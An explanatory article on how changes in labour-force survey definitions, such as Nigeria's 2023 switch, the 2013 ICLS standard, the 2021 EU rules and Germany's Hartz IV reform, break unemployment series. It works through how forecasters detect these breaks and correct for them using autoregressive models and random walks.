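# Structural breaks from changed labour-force definitions, and how forecasters detect and correct them

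## How people are counted as employed or unemployed, and what a series break is

Most countries measure unemployment with a labour force survey. Interviewers question a sample of households, and statisticians use the answers to classify everyone of working age as employed, unemployed, or outside the labour force. Statistical offices sometimes change the written rules for this classification or the way they ask the questions. The published figures can then jump even though nobody has gained or lost a job. A series break is the point from which a published series is no longer comparable with its earlier values. Breaks are a problem for anyone who reads the figures, but especially for forecasters, who must predict the new figures with models fitted to the old ones.

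In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 510 work twenty hours or more in a given week, 60 work fewer than twenty, 30 have no work and are looking for it, and 400 neither work nor look. The statistical office has always required at least twenty hours of work to count someone as employed, and has counted the 60 short-hours workers as unemployed. That makes 90 unemployed people in a labour force of 600, a rate of 15%. If the office lowers the threshold to one hour, the 60 are then counted as employed and the rate falls to 5%. A forecaster who predicted 15.1% the month before would be wrong by about ten percentage points without having misjudged the economy. Nigeria's statistical office made a change of this kind in 2023.

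### The three states and their rates

Interviewers ask what people did during a short reference period, usually one week, and statisticians then apply the criteria for each status in a fixed order. Anyone who worked at least one hour for pay or profit in that period is employed, as is anyone temporarily away from a job because of, say, holiday or illness. Anyone else is unemployed if they took steps to find work in the past four weeks and could start now. The remaining people are outside the labour force.

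People are classified first by whether they have a job, then by whether they are looking for one, and only then by other activities such as study. *Statistics of Employment, Unemployment, Underemployment* (2003), a training manual from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, gives two examples. A person who has a job and is looking for another counts as employed. A student without a job who is looking for work and could take it counts as unemployed. To count as looking for work, a person must have done something specific, such as applying to an employer or asking friends; saying that they are looking is not enough.

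Write E for the number of employed people, U for the unemployed and P for the working-age population. The labour force is E + U, and the three usual rates are:

- unemployment rate = 100 × U / (E + U)
- employment rate = 100 × E / P
- participation rate = 100 × (E + U) / P

The unemployment rate is a percentage of the labour force, while the participation and employment rates are percentages of P. In the made-up country, participation is 60% before and after the change, while the employment rate rises from 51% to 57%. Any two of these rates determine the third, because the employment rate equals the participation rate times the share of the labour force in work (60 × 0.85 = 51). The ILO manual uses "rate of employment" for E divided by the labour force, whereas many statistical offices use "employment rate" for E divided by P, the sense used above.

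### The standards of 1982 and 2013

Countries' rules for counting people as employed or unemployed come from standards set by the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which has met about every five years since 1923 (Hussmanns, Mehran and Verma, 1990, *Surveys of economically active population, employment, unemployment and underemployment*). Countries have considerable freedom in applying these standards, so two statistical offices can cite the same standard and still count people differently.

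The standard that the 13th conference adopted in 1982 defined the employed as people who did "some work" for a wage, for profit or for family gain, and let statisticians read "some work" as at least one hour. The ILO manual gives two main reasons for such a low threshold. It catches casual, short-time and irregular work, and it makes total labour input match total production, so that economists can analyse employment alongside the national accounts. It also restricts unemployment to a total lack of work. With a threshold of twenty hours, as in the made-up country, "unemployed" also covers people who have some work. The one-hour threshold was never compulsory, though, and the 1982 standard allowed higher ones.

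The conference also tied employment to the production boundary of the national accounts, which defines the activities that count towards measured output. Growing food for one's own household falls inside that boundary, so a subsistence farmer counted as employed under the 1982 definition, but only if the crop made up an important part of what the household consumed.

The 19th International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) made employment only one of five forms of work, defined as work done for others in exchange for pay or profit. The others are production for one's own use, unpaid training, volunteering, and a residual group that includes unpaid work ordered by a court. A farmer who grows maize mainly to eat it is working but no longer counts as employed, while one who grows it mainly to sell counts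 as employed even if the family eats part of the crop. Unpaid relatives who help in a family shop also still count as employed, because the household earns the profit.

| | 1982 standard and its guidelines | 2013 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Some work for wage, salary, profit or family gain | Any activity for pay or profit |
| Minimum work | One hour in a week or a day; longer limits possible | One hour in a week |
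| Farming mainly for one's own household | Employment, if important to the household's consumption | Outside employment |
| Unpaid trainees in a firm | Employed, if they take part in its production | Outside employment |
| Job search | Specific steps in a recent period; countries may relax the test | Any step in the last four weeks or month; no relaxation |
| Availability | During the reference period | During the reference period, which countries may extend to two weeks in total |

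The row on job search leaves out a change. In 1982 the conference allowed countries to relax the search test where, for example, most people were self-employed or there were hardly any labour exchanges. Someone without work who was ready to start could then count as unemployed without having looked for a job. The 2013 standard has no such option. It puts people who want a job and could start, but have not searched, into a new category called the potential labour force, which despite its name lies outside the labour force. The ILO's *Report of the International Labour Organization on recent developments in work* (2017) describes the definition of unemployment as unchanged, which is true of the three tests but much less true for a country that had relaxed the search test.

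In the same report, the ILO expected the narrower definition of employment to lower the employment rate and raise the unemployment rate, with the largest effects in countries that had counted many own-use farmers as employed. Walsh (2014), in *Overview of new ICLS resolution*, says only that unemployment "may" rise, and expects larger effects for women.

A further revision in October 2023 left the definitions of employment and unemployment unchanged, so it does not affect unemployment forecasts. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work* (2023) aligned the standard with the international classification for time-use surveys. Cooking, cleaning or childcare for one's own household now counts as work however briefly a person does it, whereas the one-hour minimum applied before.

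### Changes of definition, of method and of weights

A definition change is a change in the rule that decides whether a person counts as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. It is only one way to break a series. The broader term, measurement change, covers any change to the definition, questionnaire or survey method that can move the figures while the economy stays the same.

The wording of a questionnaire can affect who is counted as employed because, as Hussmanns and colleagues point out, respondents and interviewers tend to have a narrower notion of "work" than the survey does. A woman who sells eggs from her yard may well answer no when an interviewer asks whether she worked last week, but yes when the interviewer reads out a list of activities that includes selling eggs. She would be counted as employed only in the second interview, even though both use the same definition.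 Moving from face-to-face interviews to the telephone or the web, or letting one household member answer for the rest, can have similar effects.

Hussmanns and colleagues point out that when a statistical office repeats a survey with the same design, much the same errors affect every round, and nobody notices them without comparing the results with an outside source. A steady error does limited harm to a forecaster because it affects the level of the series and largely drops out of the month-to-month changes. When the office improves the survey, the error shrinks and the level shifts, which makes the forecast worse even though the data are better.

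A change in population weights can also break a series of headcounts while leaving the rates almost unchanged. A person's weight is the number of people they represent in the sample, perhaps 1,500. Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, describe how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives larger weights to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in a particular month. If a new census shows that the population is 2% larger than the office had assumed, and the office raises every weight by 2%, the number of employed people rises by 2% and all three rates stay the same. If the census instead finds more young adults than assumed, their weights rise by more than other people's, and the unemployment rate also rises because young adults are more often unemployed.

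### Counts of benefit claimants

Newspapers often report a second unemployment figure, the number of people claiming unemployment benefits, which comes from administrative records and costs little to produce. The international definition of unemployment makes no reference to benefits, and the ILO manual warns that registered unemployment is more a measure of benefit entitlement than of unemployment. The register omits jobseekers who have no right to benefits, although the survey counts them as unemployed.

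Claimant counts also have breaks when governments change benefit rules. Before 2013 the British count covered people on Jobseeker's Allowance. The government then began to introduce Universal Credit, a benefit that requires a wider group to look for work, including people who have a job but earn very little. According to *Alternative Claimant Count statistics January 2013 to May 2022*, including these claimants raises the official count regardless of how the economy performs. Someone with five hours of paid work a week can therefore be in the claimant count and also be classed as employed in the labour force survey.

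To correct for this, the British government modelled what the claimant count would have been if Universal Credit had been fully in place since 2013. *New Alternative Claimant Count statistics background information and methodology* presents the result as a consistent series that supplements the official count without replacing it. It is useful for forecasters to know that the claimant count is unaffected by a new survey questionnaire, and that a new benefit rule doesn't change the survey's definitions.

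### Why answers change from one interview to the next

Many labour force surveys use a rotating panel, in which each household gives several interviews over a year or more, and some households leave and new ones join every month. The US Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 housing units a month. Interviewers contact an address for four consecutive months, stop for eight, and then return for four more. In any month, therefore, about an eighth of the households are at each of the eight interviews.

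Unemployment rates differ across the eight groups by more than chance would explain, a pattern called rotation bias. For July 2001 to December 2020, Ahn and Hamilton found an average unemployment rate of 6.7% in first interviews and 5.8% in eighth interviews. Participation was 65.7% in first interviews and 64.0% in eighth interviews. Researchers have also found higher unemployment in first interviews in the Netherlands and New Zealand.

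The cause is less certain. People may misunderstand the questions at first and learn what they mean. That would fit the figures for 2001 to 2008, when the unemployment rate fell by 0.21 points with each interview among people without a high school diploma and by only 0.05 points among college graduates. But the less educated group also had about four times as much unemployment, and Ahn and Hamilton show that the bias rises and falls roughly in proportion to a group's unemployment rate. The bias grew for almost every group in the years after the 2008 recession and shrank again later, and it is hard to see why a recession would have made college graduates more confused by the questions.

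Their preferred explanation is that some people feel stigma about repeatedly telling a government agency that they cannot find work, lose interest in the interviews, and give answers that shorten them. A respondent over 50 who says "retired", for instance, gets fewer questions. People who answer for themselves account for half the observations but two-thirds of the bias, which also suggests stigma. This is decent circumstantial evidence, though nobody has observed the motive directly. The first interview is also imperfect, because interviewers miss some working people on the first visit and reach them only later.

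Rotation bias is steady and goes unnoticed as long as the mix of first and later interviews stays constant. If a statistical office restarted its panel with entirely new households, every answer in the opening month would come from a first interview. The unemployment rate would therefore start high and then drift down as the households went through their later interviews, even with no change in the economy.

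### A level shift in a small series

Five months of invented data illustrate a few more terms that forecasters need. The unemployment rate averages 8% on the old measure, but it rose above that after a bad winter and is now drifting back. In April, the statistics office switches to a new measure that gives a rate two percentage points lower than the old one would.

| Month | Old measure (%) | New measure (%) | Published (%) |
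|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9.6 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| February | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| March | 8.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| April | 8.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| May | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Persistence, ρ, is the share of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period. On the old measure, the gap above 8% halves each month, from 1.6 points to 0.8 to 0.4, so ρ is 0.5. The level shift, δ, is the lasting change in the series, calculated as the new measure minus the old. Here it is −2 points. The forecast origin is the last observation available when someone makes a forecast.

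A forecaster whose origin is March sees 8.4%, expects half of the 0.4-point gap to remain, and predicts 8.2% for April. The office publishes 6.2%. The forecast is an overestimate, a forecast above the value later published, and it is too high by exactly the size of the level shift. (What happens to the forecasts after that depends on the model.)

The published rate fell by 2.2 points between March and April. The economy accounts for 0.2 points of that and the new measure for the other 2.0, but only the second and third columns show this. In the published column alone, April looks like a hiring boom that cut unemployment by two points. The May figure would help to distinguish a temporary boom from a change of measure. After a temporary boom, half of the new gap would close and the rate would rise back to 7.1%; after the change of measure, it is 6.1%. However, a lasting improvement in the economy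 could produce the same published figures as the change of measure, in which case the published series alone can't distinguish the two.

Treating δ as fixed is a simplification. Rotation bias, for example, grows when unemployment is high, so a redesign that removed it would shift the series more in a recession than in a boom. This is a good reason to track the old and new measures together for some time. In 2013 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians asked countries to document changes by means such as publishing both series for at least a year after adopting the new standard.

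## Working out which figures a new definition raises or lowers

A definition change only moves people between employment, unemployment and the group outside the labour force, so a forecaster can work out which figures will rise or fall without waiting for a year of data published under both definitions. The forecaster lists the groups whose status changes, enters them in a table of old status against new status, and recalculates each rate from the new totals.

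### From groups to rates

Suppose that of 100 people of working age, 55 are employed, 5 are unemployed and 40 are outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is 5/60, or 8.33%. The statistical office then lowers the number of hours a person must work to count as employed, and one of the unemployed, who does a few hours of paid work a week, is reclassified as employed.

| Old status | New: employed | New: unemployed | New: outside | Old total |
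|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Unemployed | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Outside | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| New total | 56 | 4 | 40 | 100 |

The rows add up to the old figures and the columns to the new ones. The new rate is 4/60, or 6.67%. Both classifications must cover the same people in the same week. If the old totals come from last year's survey and the new ones from this year's, the table mixes reclassification with ordinary hiring and firing.

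Suppose five people in a labour force of 60 are unemployed, so the unemployment rate is 8.33%. If a better questionnaire picks up casual jobs and five people move from outside the labour force into employment, the rate falls to 5/65, or 7.69%, because the labour force grows while the number of unemployed people stays the same. If the statistical office instead relaxes its job-search test and one person moves from outside the labour force into unemployment, the rate rises to 6/61, or 9.84%.

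These moves differ greatly in strength. With L for the labour force and u for the unemployment rate (as a fraction), a small reclassification changes the rate by approximately

Δu ≈ (ΔU − u × ΔL) / L

In the example, counting one person from outside the labour force as employed lowers the unemployment rate by only 0.14 percentage points, while counting one as unemployed raises it by 1.50 points. It would take eleven newly employed people to offset one newly unemployed person. When a new rule adds people to both groups, the rate rises if the share of unemployed among them is higher than the existing unemployment rate, and falls if it is lower.

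A new definition can also change the inactivity rate and output per worker. The inactivity rate is the percentage of the working-age population outside the labour force. Output per worker is gross domestic product (GDP) divided by the number of employed people. A new definition of employment normally does not change GDP, so output per worker falls when the statistical office counts more people as employed.

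| People move from | Unemployment rate | Employment rate | Inactivity rate | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed to employed | Falls | Rises | Same | Falls |
| Outside to employed | Falls | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Outside to unemployed | Rises | Same | Falls | Same |

Moving people in the opposite direction reverses the sign of every change. A model fitted to the old data keeps predicting the old measure, so it overestimates figures that the new definition lowers and underestimates those it raises. If the statistical office starts counting some people previously outside the labour force as employed, the model overestimates the unemployment rate, inactivity and output per worker. If the office counts them as unemployed instead, the model still overestimates inactivity but underestimates the unemployment rate. Both changes enlarge the labour force, so its growth alone is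 not enough to predict the direction of the error in the unemployment rate.

### Nigeria's fall from 33.3% to 5.3%

Nigeria has used three different thresholds for weekly working hours in little more than a decade. Until 2014, its National Bureau of Statistics counted anyone who worked fewer than 40 hours a week as unemployed. It then lowered the threshold to 20 hours, and later to one hour.

The last survey under the 20-hour rule covered the fourth quarter of 2020. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics* (2021) put the labour force at 69.7 million people and the unemployed at 23.2 million, or 33.3%. Of the unemployed, 12.2 million had done no work in the previous week and 11.0 million had worked 1 to 19 hours. The report has enough detail to apply all three rules to the same interviews.

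| Who counts as unemployed, Q4 2020 | Number (millions) | Rate, all ages (%) | Ages 15–24 (%) | Ages 55–64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone working under 40 hours | 39.1 | 56.1 | 73.2 | 51.5 |
| Anyone working under 20 hours | 23.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 25.9 |
| Only people with no work at all | 12.2 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 5.2 |

In these data, replacing the 20-hour rule with the one-hour rule lowers the rate by 15.8 points. The drop is 14.9 points for the youngest group and 20.7 for the oldest, so a forecaster who models each age group separately would need a separate correction for each.

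In August 2023 the bureau published the first results of its new survey. *A Press Release on the Nigeria Labour Force Survey (NLFS)* (Adeniran, 2023) gives an unemployment rate of 5.3% for the fourth quarter of 2022 and 4.1% for the first quarter of 2023. The published rate therefore fell by 28 points between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022. A forecaster who knew about the hours rule and subtracted 15.8 points would have predicted 17.5%, still 12 points too high.

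Part of the remainder comes from other changes to the survey, which the National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigeria Labour Force Survey (NLFS)* (2023) sets out side by side:

- The working-age population used to stop at 64 and now has no upper limit. More than 61% of people over 64 are in employment, so this mostly adds employed people.
- The new questionnaire asks explicitly about temporary absence from a job, which also adds employed people.
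- Subsistence farmers, who used to count as employed if they worked 20 hours, are now outside the labour force. This pushes the unemployment rate up.
- The sample comes from a newer list of buildings, and interviewers work throughout the year instead of for 17 to 21 days each quarter.
- Interviewers now work from Wednesday to Sunday, so that they meet more people in person and rely less on other household members to answer for them.

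The last change probably lowered the unemployment rate too, because answers given on someone else's behalf can miss a good deal of employment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measuring Participation in Own-Use Production of Goods in a Census* (2022). The rule on subsistence farming had a small effect. Subsistence farmers made up about 5% of the working-age population in the fourth quarter of 2022, and counting them as employed would have lowered the unemployment rate from 5.3% to about 5.0%.

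The two surveys are also two years apart, and the earlier one took place during the pandemic. The World Bank's *Nigeria's dichotomy* describes a recalculation of the older data using the new definition of unemployment and the new treatment of working age, temporary absence and subsistence farming. On that basis, the unemployment rate was always in single digits before 2018, rose sharply during the pandemic, and was back in single digits by the end of 2022, so the 17.5% was unusual.

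At the launch, Adeniran said the lower figures are due "strictly" to the change in methodology (*Keynote Speech by the Statistician-General of the Federation*, whose heading misprints the year as 2022). He was right to warn journalists against reporting that unemployment had fallen from 33.3%. But if the World Bank's recalculation is roughly correct, some of the fall was probably a real recovery from the pandemic. It is hard to say how much, because the recalculation harmonises definitions but cannot undo the differences in sampling and fieldwork. Even the old series is shaky in 2020, because the bureau interviewed people by telephone in the second quarter, when the rate was 27.1%, and face to face in the fourth.

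The speech also reports that only 7.1% of working people in the new survey worked between 1 and 19 hours a week. If all of them counted as unemployed, as they would have under the old threshold, the rate would be about 12% instead of 5.3%, and about 11% instead of 4.1%. The hours rule therefore changes the rate by about 7 points in the new data, compared with 16 points in 2020, when 19% of those who did any work were on such short hours. Both are valid estimates of the rule's effect, and they differ because the rule applies to a different population each time. The hours threshold thus accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the 28-point fall, depending on which survey is used to measure the share of short-hours workers.

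### Farming for one's own household

Excluding own-use farming from employment, as the 2013 standard does, matters far more in some countries than it did for Nigeria's unemployment rate. *Who Is Employed?* (Gaddis, Oseni and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect by classifying the same respondents under both the 1982 and 2013 standards, using national household surveys from Nigeria (2015–16) and Malawi (2016–17).

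| Employment rate (%) | 1982 standard | 2013 standard | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, rural men | 61.7 | 44.0 | −17.7 |
| Nigeria, rural women | 52.8 | 41.1 | −11.7 |
| Nigeria, urban men | 56.9 | 54.2 | −2.7 |
| Nigeria, urban women | 52.8 | 50.8 | −2.0 |
| Malawi, rural men | 68.7 | 56.3 | −12.4 |
| Malawi, rural women | 60.8 | 41.7 | −19.1 |
| Malawi, urban men | 66.7 | 64.2 | −2.5 |
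| Malawi, urban women | 44.2 | 40.1 | −4.1 |

A model fitted to the old figures would greatly overestimate rural employment in both Nigeria and Malawi. Employment falls by less than the number of subsistence farmers because many of them also trade or do paid work, and one hour of that a week is enough to count as employed. Nigerian women are slightly more likely than men to farm for their own household, but their employment rate falls by less because they also run more small businesses. In Malawi, women have fewer such alternatives, and their employment rate falls by more than men's.

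The effect also depends on the season. The new rule depends on what farmers say they intend to do with their produce, and interviewers asked them at the start and end of the growing season. In Nigeria 29% said at the start that they produced only or mainly for sale, and 41% said so at the end. The share rose from 22% to 48% in two districts of Malawi, and from 76% to 82% in four fairly commercial districts of Ghana. Almost a third of the Nigerian farmers interviewed both times gave a different answer the second time, and some of them switched from sale to own use. In Malawi much of the change came from a shift in the work itself. By the end of the season few people were still tending maize, which they mostly eat, and more were looking after goats, which they mostly sell. The Nigerian rates in the table come from the end of the season, so the effect at planting time would probably be larger.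 If so, applying the same level shift to every quarter would leave a seasonal pattern in the forecast errors.

Measured output per worker rises when the new definition lowers employment. Food that a household grows for itself still counts towards GDP, but the farmer who grows it no longer counts as employed. The rise is largest in agriculture, as the World Bank's *Working hard and not being counted?* explains, and a model fitted to the old figures underestimates the new ones. Agriculture's share of employment also falls. Among rural Nigerian men, it drops from 60% to 33%, even though none of them has stopped farming.

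The new definition raises the unemployment rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain. In the example with 100 people, moving five own-use farmers from employment to outside the labour force raises the rate from 8.33% to 9.09%. If one of the five is looking for a job and could start, that person counts as unemployed and the rate reaches 10.71%. Gaddis and colleagues leave open whether many farmers will meet both conditions.

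Before-and-after comparisons from other countries agree, but they are weaker evidence because they use different surveys from different years. Data2X's *Fulfilling the Promise of Better Data on Gender and Work* reports that participation in Rwanda had been 84% for women and 83% for men. After the new standard, both rates fell and a gap of almost 20 points opened between them. In Côte d'Ivoire, women's participation fell from 63% in 2012 to 50% in 2016. The figures for Myanmar hardly changed, possibly because many people there combine farming for themselves with work that earns an income. Laos showed a large drop, but its two surveys were seven years apart. The Lao National Assembly later revised its development plan to fit the new definition, cutting the target for agriculture's share of employment from 64% to 39%.

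### The European rules of 2021

In January 2021 a new regulation for labour force surveys took effect in the European Union. It kept the general definitions of employment and unemployment but changed how countries apply them, including the order of the survey questions. *EU labour force survey* (2022), by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, describes the changes and the direction in which each is expected to move the figures, other things being equal.

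| Rule from 2021 | Expected effect on employment |
|---|---|
| The questionnaire must state the one-hour rule clearly; some countries add questions on small and casual jobs | Up |
| People absent for "other" reasons, including temporary lay-off, are employed only if the absence should last three months or less | Down, especially in a slump |
| People on parental leave are employed if they have job-related income or benefits, or if the leave should last three months or less | Possibly down in Austria and Germany, up in Hungary |
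| Seasonal workers are employed in the off-season only if they keep doing regular tasks for the job | Unclear |
| Farming mainly for own use no longer counts | Down where it is common |
| The upper age limit for employment is 89 everywhere | Depends on the old national limit |

The regulation also narrowed the list of activities that count as looking for work. This reclassifies a few people from unemployed to outside the labour force, so models built on the old definition slightly overestimate unemployment and slightly underestimate inactivity.

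Eurostat does not add these effects up, which would be hard because countries started from different national rules and most improved other parts of their surveys at the same time. Several countries reported no break. France and Spain postponed the new treatment of lay-offs because they wanted consistent figures during the pandemic. A forecaster therefore has to fill in the table country by country.

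Italy is a good example because its statistical office, Istat, has published the complete table. Many Italian firms cut hours through the *Cassa integrazione*, a public scheme that supplements the wages of temporarily laid-off workers. Under the old rule, these workers counted as employed if they received at least half their pay, however long they were absent. Since 2021, they have not counted as employed once their absence exceeds three months, according to Istat's *What changes in the new survey*. The same limit applies to self-employed people who have suspended their business. By contrast, workers on paid parental leave now count as employed even if they receive less than half their salary.

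Istat's *The impact of definition changes on employment estimates* (2021) gives the following figures, in thousands, for people aged 15 and over in 2020, with small rounding differences.

| Old status | New: employed | New: unemployed | New: outside | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 22,646 | 15 | 242 | 22,904 |
| Unemployed | 2 | 2,308 | 0 | 2,310 |
| Outside | 17 | 0 | 26,746 | 26,763 |
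| New total | 22,666 | 2,323 | 26,988 | 51,977 |

The new rule removed 257,000 people from employment and added 19,000, most of them women on parental leave. About 94% of those removed were counted as outside the labour force because they had not searched for a new job in the previous month, some because they still had one to return to. The number of unemployed people rose by only 13,000. On these totals, the unemployment rate rose from 9.16% to 9.30%, and about two-thirds of that rise came from the shrinking labour force.

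People on the wage-supplement scheme made up nearly half of those who lost employed status. However, 82% of people on the scheme in the week of their interview counted as employed under both definitions, and only 13% changed status.

The size of the shift depended on the state of the economy. The new rule would have removed 45,000 people from employment in 2018 and 41,000 in 2019, about a sixth of the number in 2020. It changed the employment rate for ages 15 to 64 by no more than 0.1 percentage points in those two years, but lowered it by 1 point in the second quarter of 2020, during the lockdown, and by 0.6 points in the second half of that year. A forecaster who had measured the gap in 2019 and treated it as permanent would have corrected in the right direction, but by only about a tenth of the amount needed for the spring of 2020.

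### Germany's benefit reform of January 2005

Germany's Hartz IV reform changed the register of jobseekers rather than a survey, and it raised the unemployment count. On 1 January 2005 the government replaced the separate systems of unemployment benefits and welfare for the long-term unemployed with a single flat-rate payment. Welfare recipients who were able to work but had not been registered at an employment office now joined the official count. In the terms used above, they moved from outside the labour force into unemployment. The German broadcaster DW reported that Wolfgang Clement, the economics and labour minister, called the coming rise "purely a statistical effect".

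In January the unadjusted count rose by 573,000 to 5.037 million, and much of the increase was due to winter. The December figure had been under 4.5 million, and DW's *Over 5 Million German Unemployed Seen* (2005) reports that Clement had expected about 4.8 million even without the newly counted welfare recipients. After seasonal adjustment the rise was 227,000, close to the 200,000 or more welfare recipients he had expected to join the count. Reuters' *German Jobless Rise to Over Five Million* (2005) quotes the head of the Federal Labour Office as saying "Unemployment has not increased but it is now fully documented", which can't be quite right for the unadjusted count.

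Forecasters knew about the change in advance and allowed for it. Haver Analytics' *Regulatory Change Raises Unemployment in Germany, Even as Jobs Show Modest Growth* (2005) reports that they predicted a seasonally adjusted increase of 125,000 to 150,000, which underestimated the rise by 77,000 to 102,000. The number of newly counted people was uncertain. In a press report reproduced by the German Historical Institute, Clement put it at 360,000 when the February figures came out and said that unemployment would have been around 4.85 million without the reform.

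Germany's unemployment rate under the international definition, which does not depend on benefits, showed no comparable jump in early 2005, according to Haver Analytics' *Good News on German Unemployment* (2006).

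## Why a model fitted before the change misses in one direction

A forecasting model's errors normally fall on both sides of zero and roughly cancel out. A definition change adds an error that always has the same sign. Its size depends mainly on the forecast horizon and on whether the forecast origin lies before or after the change. A two-parameter model is enough to work this out.

### The average error in a simple model

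In a first-order autoregression, next month's unemployment rate depends only on this month's rate and a random shock. Let xₜ be the rate on the old measure in month t, μ its long-run average, ρ its persistence (here between 0 and 1) and εₜ the shock, which averages zero:

xₜ = μ + ρ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

After h months, a share ρʰ of any gap between the rate and its average μ remains, so if the rate is x₀ at the forecast origin, the forecast for h months later is μ + ρʰ(x₀ − μ).

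Suppose the statistical office then changes the definition, and the change adds δ to every published figure from that month on, while the forecaster keeps the old values of μ and ρ. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a negative average error means the forecasts are too high.

When the forecast origin lies before the break and the target month after it, the outcome averages μ + ρʰ(x₀ − μ) + δ. Subtracting the forecast leaves

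average error = δ

at every horizon. When the origin lies after the break, the forecaster starts from a published figure of x₀ + δ. The forecast becomes μ + ρʰ(x₀ + δ − μ), which already contains ρʰδ of the shift, so

average error = δ − ρʰδ = (1 − ρʰ)δ

Suppose μ = 8, ρ = 0.9 and δ = −2, and the economy is exactly at its average. The published rate drops from 8% to 6% and stays there.

| Months ahead | Forecast made before the break (%) | Too high by | Forecast made after the break (%) | Too high by |
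|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.54 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.94 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 7.44 | 1.44 |
| 24 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 7.84 | 1.84 |

The error in the one-month forecasts falls from 2 points to 0.2 in a single month, but the year-ahead forecasts are still 1.44 points too high, and they will be just as far out next month and the month after. A forecaster who checks only the one-month forecasts might therefore think the problem has solved itself. Lower persistence makes the short-run error larger. With ρ = 0.5, the one-month forecasts would stay 1 point too high.

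The same factor appears in a more general result by Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*. They split the forecast error of an autoregression into nine parts. Only the parts that involve the average of the series, or the distance between the forecast origin and that average, push forecasts systematically in one direction.

A definition change normally shifts the long-run average of the series, which biases the forecasts even of a model that described the old data perfectly. Many other problems with a model don't push its errors in one direction. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) consider a regression in which every parameter changes except the long-run average of the variable it forecasts. The errors get larger but still average zero. They also average zero when the model leaves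 out a relevant variable, as long as that variable's own average stays the same.

### A jump followed by a small constant

Let Sₜ be a step indicator that is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. The published rate is yₜ = xₜ + δSₜ. Putting this into the autoregression gives an equation in published figures only:

yₜ = μ + ρ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + δ(Sₜ − ρSₜ₋₁) + εₜ

In the first month of the new definition, Sₜ is 1 and Sₜ₋₁ is 0, so the extra term equals δ. From the second month on, both are 1 and the term equals (1 − ρ)δ. In the example, the term is −2 points in the first month and −0.2 points in every month after that. The monthly −0.2 points keep the rate at 6%. Without them, the equation would pull the rate back towards 8%.

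Unlike a change of definition, a real improvement in the economy lowers the unemployment rate gradually. Suppose a reform helps people find jobs faster and eventually lowers average unemployment from 8% to 6%. It changes the intercept of the equation by (1 − ρ)δ, again −0.2 points a month, but the rate does not jump at the start. After k months the rate has moved by (1 − ρᵏ)δ, and it takes seven months to cover half the distance.

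| Month after the change | Rate after a new definition (%) | One-month forecast error | Rate after the reform (%) | One-month forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | −2.0 | 7.80 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 6.00 | −0.2 | 7.62 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 6.00 | −0.2 | 7.46 | −0.2 |
| 12 | 6.00 | −0.2 | 6.56 | −0.2 |

The two histories of forecast errors differ only in the first month. After that, a forecaster can't tell a new definition from a better labour market from the errors alone, although the rate itself follows a quite different path in each case.

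Castle and colleagues (2016) similarly argue that shifts in the economy rarely leave a neat step in economic data generally, because they take time to work through. A neat step is therefore some evidence of a measurement change, but the first new figure alone is weak evidence because it could also be an error that the statistical office will later correct. A lasting break and a temporary error call for opposite responses, so a forecaster who mistakes one for the other makes the next forecast worse.

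Whether a series "has a break" also depends on the model. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, point out that a model with the right step terms has the same parameters before and after the change. In the equation above, for example, μ, ρ and δ are constant throughout, and only a model that leaves out the extra term goes wrong.

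### Why the errors keep coming back

Most regressions, vector autoregressions (systems in which each variable depends on the recent past of all of them) and error-correction models (built around a long-run relationship between variables) forecast a return to a fixed average. Castle and colleagues (2016) show that after a shift, all of these models keep correcting towards the old average, however far it is from the new one. New data do not help as long as the parameters stay the same. In the example, the forecaster sees 6% every month, and the model keeps predicting a rise.

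A random walk model uses the latest figure as its forecast at every horizon, so it has no μ for a new definition to make obsolete. If the forecaster in the example had used one, the first forecast would also have been 2 points too high on average. The next forecast would have been 6%, the latest figure, with an average error of zero.

The cost is accuracy in normal times, because unemployment really does tend to return towards its average and a random walk ignores that. Let V be the variance of the rate around its average. For forecasts from an origin after the break, the mean squared errors are

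- old autoregression: (1 − ρ²ʰ)V + (1 − ρʰ)²δ²
- random walk: 2(1 − ρʰ)V

The uncorrected model's mean squared error minus the random walk's is (1 − ρʰ)²(δ² − V), where δ is the level shift and V is the variance of the series. The random walk is therefore more accurate at every horizon if the level shift is larger than the standard deviation of the series, and less accurate if it is smaller. If the rate in the example has a standard deviation of 1 point, the root-mean-square error twelve months ahead is 1.73 points for the uncorrected model and 1.20 for the random walk. Without the break, the uncorrected model's error would be 0.96 points.

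Castle and colleagues (2016) forecast annual British GDP growth one quarter ahead from 2008 to early 2011, when growth had collapsed. Forecasts from an autoregression were too high by 1.13 points on average, compared with 0.11 for a random walk. But the random walk's forecasts were noisier, so the typical errors were almost the same, at 1.65 points for the autoregression and 1.61 for the random walk. For the British unemployment rate in 2009–2014, which had no such shift, the random walk had a typical error of 1.00 points, compared with 0.79 for the best model whose forecasts returned to an average. In 1944–1949, when unemployment did shift, the random walk was among the most accurate models.

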